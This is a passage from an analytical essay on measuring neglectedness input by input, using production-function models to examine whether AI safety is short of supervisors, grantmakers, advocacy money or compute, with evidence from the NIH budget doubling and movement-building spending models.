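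But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staff. Grants grew by a larger percentage than staff, which can't happen with constant returns to scale unless something else grew too. The budget and the supply of good applicants probably did. Coefficient Giving also judged the impact of its own grants, and money granted is only a step towards progress.

### Too few senior people in AI safety

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even when an organisation has funding, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust because a bad hire would do too much harm.

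The number of trainees fits this account. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If four trained juniors are waiting for a supervisor and there is money to pay everyone, hiring someone who can manage all four adds five people's work, while hiring a fifth junior adds almost nothing.

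Some larger organisations don't fit the pattern. MATS Research found that they had room for more staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. Many fellowships also leave places unfilled. Either there are fewer good juniors than the totals suggest, or the people selecting them have too little time to recognise them.

A second claim is that generalists are scarcer than researchers. Generalists run programmes, manage projects, recruit staff and organise the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements, and few training programmes prepare people for this work. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. Senior posts, such as head of operations, are the hardest to fill because candidates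 tend to lack either experience or commitment.

An employer can reject hundreds of applicants and still be short of staff. 80,000 Hours noted that a typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of candidates, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still reject most of them. But the evidence that generalists are scarcer than researchers is mainly anecdotes and the small number of training places, and nobody has compared how much one more generalist would add with how much one more researcher would.

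### Whether money can do without grantmakers

Grantmakers find, examine and recommend projects for a foundation to fund. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people do this work full time for AI safety, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. While he worked at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that probably deserved money wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them properly.

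His former colleague Luke Muehlhauser made the same case in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures, its main funder. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

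A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year adds only the value that would be lost by waiting, not the full $30 million, because the money could still be granted later. If a year's delay reduces the value of a grant by 10%, granting $30 million one year earlier is worth $3 million. If the post costs $300,000 a year in total, a 1% loss from delay is enough to justify it. The case is weaker for the field as a whole if the new grantmaker would otherwise have supervised researchers.

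The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that he thought could each use another $10 million, though he meant the list only as a quick illustration. The fund hires people for a month or two to review applications, and they then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it doesn't.

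Another reader pointed out that almost all five had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. They imply different shortages:

| Reason for the funding gap | What is scarce | Would faster vetting close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants several funders, and other funders' money is harder to get | Money from other funders | Not at Coefficient Giving |
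| It could use more money, but with less effect than Coefficient Giving requires | Projects above the funder's standard | No, unless the standard fell |
| It only recently became able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmaker time | Yes |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmaker time | Yes |

Only the last two reasons support the claim that a shortage of grantmakers is holding up funding, and Muehlhauser didn't say how common each one is. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applies to which applicant. The fund could then run a good test of how well money can replace grantmaker time by funding the organisations in the last two rows after a quick check. If they did about as well as fully vetted ones, most of the missing grantmaker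 time would be unnecessary.

Other commenters proposed vetting grants less rigorously or hiring slightly weaker grantmakers. Both proposals try to get more out of the scarce input, as Goldratt advised. Suppose a fully vetted grant is worth 1 today and 1 − d if it waits a year, while a quickly vetted grant is worth 1 − v today. Quick vetting is better than waiting whenever v is smaller than d. Muehlhauser's argument for hiring is that AI is advancing so fast that delaying a grant by a year greatly reduces its value, which means that d is large. The same argument supports less vetting, unless quick decisions are much worse than slow ones.

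A few harmful grants could cancel out many good ones, and one commenter said Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Donors also attach conditions to their money. Another commenter noted that legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, so grantmakers could also save time by making fewer, larger grants to organisations that are already doing well.

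Muehlhauser's strongest point in reply is that Coefficient Giving wants most of the new staff time to go into identifying missing organisations, finding founders and helping them start, rather than vetting. Money can't replace a grantmaker in that work, because without one there may be no organisation to fund. A colleague added that some renewals already go through very quickly. So it seems that money can support established groups without much grantmaker time, but can't create new ones that way.

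How much an extra grantmaker adds therefore depends on how well this active grantmaking works. Hazell cites MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019 when it was a side project and now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people. But he chose this example after it had succeeded, and he says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish. One commenter wanted much more evidence before taking such a job, and suspected that a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants should move some of its staff into direct work.

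Some readers tried to settle the matter with ratios. One assumed about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could be working in the field if they had funding. The ratio has the same weakness as counting savings in Brazil and El Salvador, because it doesn't show what one more grantmaker would achieve.

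The bottleneck may be real at the standard Coefficient Giving has chosen, even though the organisation reported receiving more than 1,500 applications in the hiring round. A rejected applicant later posted the email containing that figure and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. Muehlhauser defended a high standard partly because managers have little time to supervise new grantmakers, and research organisations described the same constraint to MATS Research.

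### Money for advocacy

Money can be plentiful for one purpose and scarce for another. In the United States, a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. According to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, research and training charities such as Redwood Research and MATS received grants of $25 million to $40 million each from Coefficient Giving, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying.

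The proposed cause is plausible. Most private foundations face legal obstacles to funding political work, and Coefficient Giving is cautious about its reputation, so their money can't easily move to advocacy when it would do more good there. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also describes policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

The figures are less convincing than the explanation. The author counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a commenter listed at least five more above $1 million, and the author admitted that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. The $310,000 is what one group spent on lobbying, while another advocacy group, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic. The industry's spending also doesn't show what an extra dollar for its opponents would achieve, since it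 might make that dollar vital or leave it with little effect.

Commenters also disagreed about where the shortage lies. One named several 501(c)(3) advocacy groups, including Palisade and PauseAI, that are also short of money, so the shortage may depend more on whether an organisation does research or advocacy than on its tax status. Some lobbying groups seem to have enough money to operate. In an October 2025 comment under *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman said he believed AIPN, one such group, already had funding for most of 2026, though he still favoured giving it more.

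The most direct sign of a money shortage comes from one reader in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience, who had looked for AI safety jobs for six to twelve months and seen one or two. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports indications that policy organisations need experienced political operators. Both can be true if the unfilled jobs are in Washington or require citizenship. But if employers can't afford to hire, more money would help immediately.

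The tax rules also change the price of this input. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) pays $658,750 after tax. A dollar given to a 501(c)(4) costs the same donor a full dollar, so it has to achieve about 1.5 times as much as a dollar given to a 501(c)(3) to be the better gift.

### Compute outside the companies

There is little published evidence on whether safety researchers outside the AI companies are short of compute. MATS Research mentions shared computing clusters only as a way for trainees to practise on large codebases. This is weak evidence that researchers have enough compute, because interviews about hiring would be unlikely to uncover a shortage.

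Ordinary compute is for sale, so a research group that can't get enough of it is usually short of money. But some research also needs access to a company's own systems. The people MATS Research interviewed said that building safety measures into commercial models can't be studied outside the leading companies. Experiments that are only meaningful at the scale of the largest models could also cost far more than an ordinary grant covers. An assessor could test for a compute shortage by counting the compute requests that funders turn down and the experiments that researchers abandon because of cost.

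### When everything is a bottleneck

Supervisors, generalists, grantmakers and advocacy money can't all offer the highest return. *Diagnosing human capital as a binding constraint to growth* explains that in growth diagnostics, the most binding constraint is the one with the highest estimated growth yield, so there is normally only one. Several inputs can be undervalued at once, but only within limits. With constant returns to scale, the inputs' ratios of output elasticity to share of resources average 1 when weighted by share. If several inputs have ratios of at least 3, they can together make up at most a third of the field's resources, and at least one other input must have a ratio below 1. People who name a bottleneck should therefore also be able to name a surplus. In AI safety, the most likely surpluses are junior researchers and money for established research charities.

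People report the shortages they run into. A foundation with unspent money notices that it lacks grantmakers, and a research manager notices that nobody has time to supervise. Many of them also have something to gain. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and MATS Research ends its report with a request for donations. They may still be right, because they also know the work best. But one commenter under Muehlhauser's post observed that almost everyone thinks they need more capacity, asked whether Coefficient Giving had a production function linking applicants, funding and grantmakers, and advised scepticism if it didn't.

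Interviews don't measure marginal returns either. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. Interviewing employers also leaves out organisations that never started because they had no money. Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and its section on grantmakers repeats Hazell's twenty-minute estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

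Even a correct diagnosis goes out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think its weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew and may eventually have become the binding constraint. Rodrik (2010) concludes in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that successful countries find and remove one constraint after another. Fields can change faster than countries. In 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that some jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between them. MATS Research's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of their work.

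### How finely to divide the inputs

Anyone who keeps dividing inputs into narrower categories will keep finding scarcer ones. A group's ratio of elasticity to share is the weighted average of its parts' ratios, so some part's ratio must be at least as high as the group's. In the invented field below, staff receive 40% of the resources.

| Category | Share of resources | Output elasticity | Ratio |
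|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 40% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Senior staff | 10% | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Senior staff who can supervise | 4% | 0.30 | 7.5 |

The rows all describe the same field. The narrower category looks like a worse bottleneck, but it can also absorb less money. If the field spends $100 million a year, $4 million of that goes to supervisors, and spending a few million more on them would greatly reduce the return to further spending. In a category as narrow as "supervisors who know chip security and speak Mandarin", a single hire might end the shortage.

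Growth diagnostics offers a way to limit how finely an assessor divides a field's inputs. Hausmann and colleagues first ask whether investments earn too little, investors keep too little of what they earn, or finance costs too much. They then ask narrower questions only about the answer that the evidence supports. An assessor can do the same with a field, dividing staff by seniority only if staff appear to be scarce. A further division is useful if the two kinds of staff can't replace each other in the time available and knowing which kind is missing would change somebody's decision.

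This rule can also combine categories. Employers want much the same person as a supervisor, grantmaker or head of operations, someone with experience who already knows AI safety. Hazell says that senior people who can manage others are scarce throughout the field. To the extent that one person could do any of these jobs, AI safety has a single shortage that employers describe differently. In that case, a foundation that fills its vacancy by hiring a research manager moves the shortage to the organisation she left.

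## Allowing for the time and cost of turning money into other inputs

Training new managers, unlike hiring them from other groups, reduces the shortage. Training takes money and time, so how much a donor can reduce a shortage of people depends on how long the donor can wait. A taxi firm with fifteen cars idle for lack of drivers can't carry more passengers tonight, but it can sell ten of the cars and pay for driving lessons. Inputs that are strong complements this year may therefore be close to substitutes over ten years.

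### A training plan for the malaria field

With 100 units of capital, 10 of labour and a σ of 0.5, the malaria field produces 1,818 a year. Suppose its managers move 20 units of capital a year into training. For the first three years, those units pay for courses and trainees' living costs and add nothing to output. Then five new workers start, and the same 20 units a year pay their salaries.

- Years 1 to 3: 100/(0.5/80 + 0.5/10) = 1,778 a year
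- From year 4: 100/(0.5/80 + 0.5/15) = 2,526 a year

The field gives up 2% of its output for three years and then produces 39% more than before. It makes up the loss about two months into the fourth year.

A small donor can do a similar calculation. One more unit of capital adds 1.65 a year if the field uses it as capital. If it goes into training, it eventually pays for a quarter of a worker, who adds 165/4, or about 41 a year, but only once the training is over. Averaged over all the years until a deadline, the return is

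return to money spent on training = (m/c) · (T − D)/T

- m is the marginal return to labour.
- c is the cost of a worker in units of capital, here 4.
- D is the delay, here three years.
- T is the number of years until the deadline, meaning the date after which further output has little value.

The next table compares three deadlines. The third column assumes the donor chooses the better use for the money, and the last column compares a trained worker who joins today with one more unit of money.

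| Years to deadline | Effect of the plan on total output | Yearly return to one unit of money | Worker's return / money's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2% | 1.65 | 100 |
| 4 | +8% | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | +27% | 29 | 5.7 |

All three rows describe the same field with the same bottleneck. A donor with a three-year deadline should probably look for another field, while one with a ten-year deadline can do about 17 times as much good here as the short-run figure suggests. An assessor who calls a field "talent-constrained" should therefore give the deadline and the time it takes to train someone.

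Training can be worthwhile even when the deadline is uncertain, as it usually is. Suppose there is a 20% chance at the end of each year that the field's work stops mattering. The trainees have a 49% chance of never doing any useful work, but the plan still raises expected output by about 19%, because the loss if the deadline comes early is small compared with the gain if it comes late.

Training also takes the time of experienced staff, who are already scarce in a field like AI safety. If one of the ten workers has to teach full time for three years, output during the delay falls to 1,618. The plan then gains only 1.5% over four years but still gains 24% over ten, so a shortage of mentors matters most when the deadline is close.

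### How conversion turns complements into substitutes

Now suppose the field can train as many people as it likes at four units of capital each, and look only at the years after training. The best plan moves about 53 units of capital into labour, which leaves 47 of capital and 23 of labour and produces 3,111. For any starting mix with at least two units of capital per worker, the best long-run output is

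F = 22.2 · (K + 4L)

This is the formula for perfect substitutes. Each project still needs people and capital together, with a σ of 0.5, but the field as a whole can replace a missing worker with four units of capital. A resource total is then accurate, as long as it counts each worker as four units of capital.

The substitution goes only one way, because a field with too many people and too little money can't turn their training back into money, although some of them could take well-paid jobs and donate. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth recruit costs no more than the first. If suitable people are hard to find, a field that tries to recruit quickly will bid up their pay.

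### When pay absorbs the money

The supply of workers also has an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in their number when pay rises by 1%. If this elasticity is ε and a field multiplies its wage bill by b, its workforce grows by a factor of b^(ε/(1+ε)). When the wage bill doubles, the workforce grows by 59% if ε is 2, but by only 26% if ε is 0.5. The rest of the money goes into higher pay, including for people who would have worked in the field anyway.

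*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) starts from the fact that most research spending is salaries. Goolsbee used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, and found that US government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

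Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives more detail on the study, which covers 1968 to 1994. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This is good evidence for Goolsbee's explanation, because a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups.

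Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If an estimate attributes a 15% increase in research to a policy, the true increase would be between 10% and 11.5%. Higher pay would account for the rest, between a quarter and a third of the apparent gain. Those percentages don't support the much stronger claim in Forbes ASAP that most of the money went into salaries instead of more research.

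He also argues that government funding crowds out private research. When it raises the salaries of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer with no government contracts has to pay more for them too, so it can afford fewer. A foundation could have the same effect on a small field. Its grantees' higher salaries would raise costs for every other organisation that hires the same people, and adding up the grants would overstate how much the field had grown.

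Later evidence supports the effect on pay better than the claim about crowding out. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studies Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004, using changes in a tax scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. It estimates that a 10% increase in the fraction of the wage covered raises those wages by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If new researchers had quickly entered the field, the long-run effect would probably have been smaller than the short-run one. But eight years is a short time to train new scientists, and the estimate doesn't directly measure the supply of researchers because it describes how firms share a subsidy with their staff.

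ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) describes a World Bank review which found that public funding led firms to invest more in research, rather than crowding out their investment. One reason might be that firms build on publicly funded discoveries, which would make public and private research complements. The finding challenges Goolsbee more on crowding out than on pay, because firms that spend more on research may partly be paying more for the same scientists.

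Higher pay can eventually turn money into labour. Goolsbee acknowledges that research subsidies can draw more people into scientific careers. An assessor who sees salaries rising in a field should therefore check whether more people are training for it. If they are, the extra spending is adding future workers, though at a high price. If something other than pay limits entry, such as a fixed number of training places, most of the extra spending is wasted.

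### Doubling a research budget in five years

Between 1998 and 2003 the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined what happened to researchers during and after the increase. They put the real increase at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using an index of biomedical research costs. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% relative to consumer prices, so higher prices probably absorbed a small part of the money.

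The number of researchers still grew far less than the budget. The number of postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate but don't yet run a laboratory) increased by 18% in the biological sciences, and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13%. Much of the new money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the average size of a new grant of the standard type grew by 59% before adjusting for inflation, while the number of new grants grew by 30%.

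Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs in biomedical laboratories rose rapidly while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, hardly changed. This looks like the shortage of supervisors in AI safety, though the figures of 18% and 13% suggest that the imbalance there is milder. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had also trained abroad. Recruiting people who are already trained avoids most of the delay, but it takes them away from somewhere else. The same is true when a cause area hires experienced staff from universities or industry.

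It is hard to tell how much more research the money produced. Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles didn't rise, even though their share of the basic research budget did. A study by Jacob and Lefgren, which Freeman and Van Reenen cite, compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much a scientist published.

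None of this isolates the effect of the doubling. Most of the years Jacob and Lefgren studied came before it, and article counts don't measure quality. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that, without knowing what would have happened otherwise, they can't rule out that the money produced more and better science. They consider the evidence consistent with the weaker claim that a slower increase would have achieved more.

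The clearest damage came when growth stopped. By 2007 the budget, adjusted using the index of research costs, was 10.9% below its 2004 level. The success rate for new applications fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. Researchers responded by applying more often, which left less time for research and put more strain on reviewers. About three quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect one. *Doubling Down* (2023), a retrospective that cites their work, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best".

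A field needs many more recruits each year while it grows than it needs to stay the same size. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5% of them each year and wants 1,500. If it grows by 250 a year, it needs about 300 recruits in each of the first two years and then only 75 a year. If it grows by 50 a year, it needs between 100 and 123 recruits a year for ten years before falling to 75. The fast plan fills its training programmes with people who will find few jobs. AI safety's fellowships would face this problem if grants stopped growing.

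Fast growth also costs more. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the cost of disruption, such as reorganising laboratories and fitting in new staff, rises more than proportionately with the speed of expansion. If it rises with the square of the speed, the disruption from adding fifty people in one year costs five times as much as the disruption from adding ten a year for five years. They therefore recommend gradual growth.

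That advice applies only if there is time to follow it. The same two economists accept in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that a sharp increase is sometimes better. A field with a deadline in five years might reasonably pay five times the disruption cost to have fifty people from the first year. It would still have to plan for what happens to them if the money stops.

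### Choosing between money and members

Two models from the effective altruism community treat these choices as a single plan over many years. In Sempere and Trammell's *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, a social movement has capital and labour. It can use both for direct work, such as delivering malaria nets, or for recruiting members, and it can invest the capital it doesn't spend. In one of the model's two versions, the movement can also hire people, and its members can earn money to donate.

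An early Cobb-Douglas version shows how the parts fit together. With M for money and N for the number of members, the equations are

direct work = s^λ · (aN)^(1−λ)

dM/dt = rM − s − b + wN(1 − a − h)

dN/dt = −dN + β · (b^μ · (hN)^(1−μ))^θ

- s is spending on direct work and b is spending on recruitment.
- a and h are the fractions of members who do direct work and who recruit. The others earn money and donate w each.
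- r is the return on investments and d is the rate at which members leave or die.
- λ and μ are the output elasticities of money in direct work and in recruitment.
- β measures how easy recruitment is. θ is below 1, so recruitment has diminishing returns.

Both w and β can change over time. Replacing the two products with CES formulas allows σ to differ from 1.

In the Cobb-Douglas version, members can switch between earning and direct work at any moment, so the best plan keeps s/(waN) equal to λ/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, the movement should spend a dollar on direct work for every dollar of donations that its direct workers give up. The plan applies the rule of equal returns per dollar at every date instead of once. Recruitment changes the number of people to divide between earning and direct work, but only gradually.

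Sempere and Trammell find that the total membership of a "patient" movement approaches a constant, under what they call reasonable assumptions about diminishing returns to recruitment. A movement is patient if

δ < r − γη

where γ is the growth rate of labour productivity and η measures how quickly additional direct work loses value, with 1 being the logarithmic case. The discount rate δ includes the yearly risk of a catastrophe, of losing the money or of the movement's values changing. If investments return 6%, productivity grows by 3% and η is 1.1, the movement is patient when δ is below 2.7%.

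In standard models of saving, this condition means that spending grows faster than productivity. A well-run movement could then have more and more money per member, so a rising ratio of money to people isn't by itself evidence of bad planning. But the result applies to movements that expect to last a very long time. A field with a 20% chance each year of reaching its deadline has a δ of about 20% and is far from meeting the condition.

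Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?* had used a simpler model to reach a related conclusion, that growth is a central consideration for a young movement, while direct work is usually better for a mature one. The model separates awareness of a movement from people's inclination towards it. This is useful for anyone who wants to turn money into public attention, because people who hear of a movement through publicity may dislike it. Awareness deserves more weight when early direct work is much more valuable than later work, as happens when a deadline is near. The paper's numerical estimates were little more than guesses, as its author said in the discussion under it.

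### Choosing between research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) centres its model on an uncertain deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AGI's risks and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research includes skilled researchers as well as knowledge, and influence ranges from personal contacts to legislation.

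Each stock grows with spending but also decays:

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 · c(t) − 0.25I

Here R is research, I is influence, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on each. The equations use Cook's default values, some of which he spent only about five minutes on. Doubling research spending adds 23% to the year's new research, and doubling influence spending adds 15% to the year's new influence. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years if nobody renews it, while research takes about 23 years. The factor c(t) falls over time because competition raises the price of influence, eventually to fifty times its 2015 level.

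A CES formula combines the two stocks into "preparedness", and the probability that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises this probability, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates, with later dates discounted.

Cook's default for ρ in this formula is 0.3 (σ of about 1.4), which makes research and influence imperfect substitutes, not complements. When Cook and Corlouer treat the two as perfect substitutes instead, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper. When they set ρ to −10 (σ of about 0.09), the funder has to spend quickly on influence because it is the scarcer of the two, given their inputs. The elasticity of substitution affects how fast to spend as well as what to buy.

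The expected deadline matters at least as much. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan spends about 30% of the funder's money a year in the first decade if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. In most scenarios, about half of this goes to research and half to influence. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook estimates that a funder who was nearly certain of a medium-length timeline and then becomes convinced of a short one gains 40% by switching to the right plan, while a funder who changes in the other direction gains 20%.

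These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year. This was still above the community's rate at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3%.

The model also can't show whether a field needs researchers more than money because, as Cook has pointed out, it "does not model labor". It treats researchers as part of the research stock, so the shortage of supervisors appears only as diminishing returns to spending, which stay the same however much the field grows. Cook and Corlouer mention that funders seemed short of both people to vet projects and projects that could use large sums. They expected grantmakers to ease both problems by helping new projects start, which would let later spending achieve more.

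### Assumptions that events have overtaken

Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022 and assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety. They based this on $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November, and without his fortune the total falls by 53%. The assumed growth rate of 20% a year also depended on his fortune. Without it, the community's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015.

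Changing the starting money or the growth rate affects the model's results less than one might expect. With half the starting money, the funder still achieves 69% as much, because existing research and influence give some chance of success. With growth of only 5% a year, the best plan is to spend more slowly, but still faster than the community was spending in 2022.

Spending has since changed far more than the model's default inputs allowed for. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. It expected to direct about $1 billion in 2026, which is a quarter of Cook's starting fund. The claim that the community spends too little may have been right in 2022, but it doesn't automatically apply to a funder that now has trouble finding enough grantmakers.

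Expected deadlines have moved closer as well. Cook's default timeline came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was then 2040, eighteen years away. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, about six years away. That is closer to the 2030 scenario, in which the median was eight years away and the best plans involved spending 25% to 35% a year. A three-year training programme would take up half of those six years, and one that produces experienced supervisors could easily take longer.

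Both models also assume that research labour comes from people, who take time to recruit and train. AI systems now do part of this work, especially coding, so a funder can buy some kinds of labour as quickly as it can rent compute. For those kinds, the delay in the training example is close to zero, but it is still several years for experienced supervisors and grantmakers. A shortage of these people may therefore soon limit a field that buys AI labour even more than it does now.

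## Reporting neglectedness input by input

A single neglectedness score doesn't show that a field lacks supervisors, and that finding is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Assessors have proposed several other ways to describe what a field needs, but most suit one kind of reader, such as a donor or a charity founder, and mislead the others.

### A separate score for each input

The smallest change to the usual framework is to give each input its own neglectedness score. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the score for an input is

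score for input i = score from the resource total + 2 log₁₀(eᵢ/sᵢ)

where eᵢ is the input's output elasticity and sᵢ is its share of the total. Importance and tractability stay the same for every reader. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the two-field example, the total puts the carbon field half a point ahead for everyone. With separate scores, workers see the malaria field a point ahead, and donors see the carbon field a point ahead.

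The difficulty is that this requires elasticities, so an assessor might prefer to list only the amounts, such as the number of researchers and the number of dollars. A worker would then no longer mistake a large budget for many other workers, but she could still choose the wrong field. Suppose one field has 20 workers and 200 units of capital, another has 15 of each, the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. The second field looks more neglected by headcount, but an additional worker would raise output by 4.5% in the first field and only 3.3% in the second, because the first has more capital than its workers can use well.

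In a comment under *Against neglectedness*, someone who had worked on the 80,000 Hours framework suggested measuring effective resources as funding^0.5 × talent^0.5, to capture cases where new funding, without new talent, makes an extra person more valuable. The formula does this if each unit of effective resources is worth the same. But under the logarithmic returns that the framework normally assumes, funding makes an extra person more valuable only if σ is below 1, and in this formula σ equals 1.

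The post argues against dismissing causes because they already have money. It points out that 80,000 Hours listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year on climate change as one argument against working on it, whereas an entrepreneur would hardly avoid an industry because money was pouring in. The comparison is a little unfair, since money also attracts competitors, but it makes sense for a worker whose skills money can't replace.

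*Against neglectedness* would go further and assess each pairing of a person with a cause, because personal fit may matter far more than diminishing returns. The commenter replied that 80,000 Hours already scores personal fit separately and lets it change a comparison by up to a factor of 100. An assessor who uses both scores has to avoid counting the same factor twice. If a shortage of statisticians raises a field's score for labour, a statistician shouldn't count that shortage again as part of her fit.

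### Ranking by the first limit

Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, ranks interventions partly by what would stop them from growing. Joey Savoie explained the method in the 2019 post mentioned earlier, which the organisation also published as *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale*. The assessor estimates how large each intervention could become before it ran out of skilled people, logistical capacity, money or people to help, then ranks it by the lowest of these limits. The limit for money is what the field could reasonably raise within two to five years, not what it has raised so far.

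Savoie argues that a shortage of surgeons would stop a surgery programme long before anything stopped a vaccination programme. Talent, logistics and funding would each stop the surgery programme before it had helped 20 million people, so it would make no difference if 200 million needed operations. He makes the same argument about wild animals. A new vaccination charity could grow much larger than a new charity for wild animals, even though there are trillions of wild animals and only about 20 million people who need any particular vaccine.

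In symbols, the method estimates

reach = min(x₁/c₁, x₂/c₂, …, xₙ/cₙ)

where xᵢ is the amount of an input the programme could obtain in the period and cᵢ is the amount it needs per person helped. This is the fixed-proportions formula, applied to the inputs a field could have in a few years instead of the ones it has now. If a surgery charity could recruit 50 surgeons who each do 400 operations a year, and could raise $20 million at $400 an operation, the surgeons limit it to 20,000 operations and the money to 50,000. Its reach is 20,000.

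The post's own charts use a cruder conversion to put different limits on one scale. They treat one million (presumably dollars) as comparable to ten full-time staff, the exchange rate in the 80,000 Hours table. A programme that needs a surgeon for every $50,000 it spends would run out of surgeons at half the size such a chart implies.

This method suits a founder, who has to find every input and wants to know how big a new charity could get. The same ranking would mislead a surgeon, because surgery ranks low due to a shortage of surgeons, which she could help fill. Savoie allows for this by saying that employees should look at how much talent limits an organisation, and donors at whether funding does.

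Abraham, who worked at Wild Animal Initiative, objected in the Charity Entrepreneurship discussion that limits can move. Farmed animal advocacy had far fewer skilled people in the 1970s and 1980s, and AI alignment had almost none only a few years before he wrote, but he didn't think this had been a reason for nobody to start. He would put the cost of raising a limit into the cost-effectiveness estimate. If X dollars help Y animals until the programme reaches its limit, and raising the limit costs another Z dollars for every further Y animals, then

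- cost per animal up to the limit = X/Y
- cost per animal beyond the limit = (X + Z)/Y

Suppose a programme can help 50,000 animals at $2 each, and raising that limit adds $3 for each further animal, bringing the cost to $5. If the best alternative costs $4 an animal, a donor should fund the first 50,000 and then switch. If it costs $6, the donor should pay to raise the limit.

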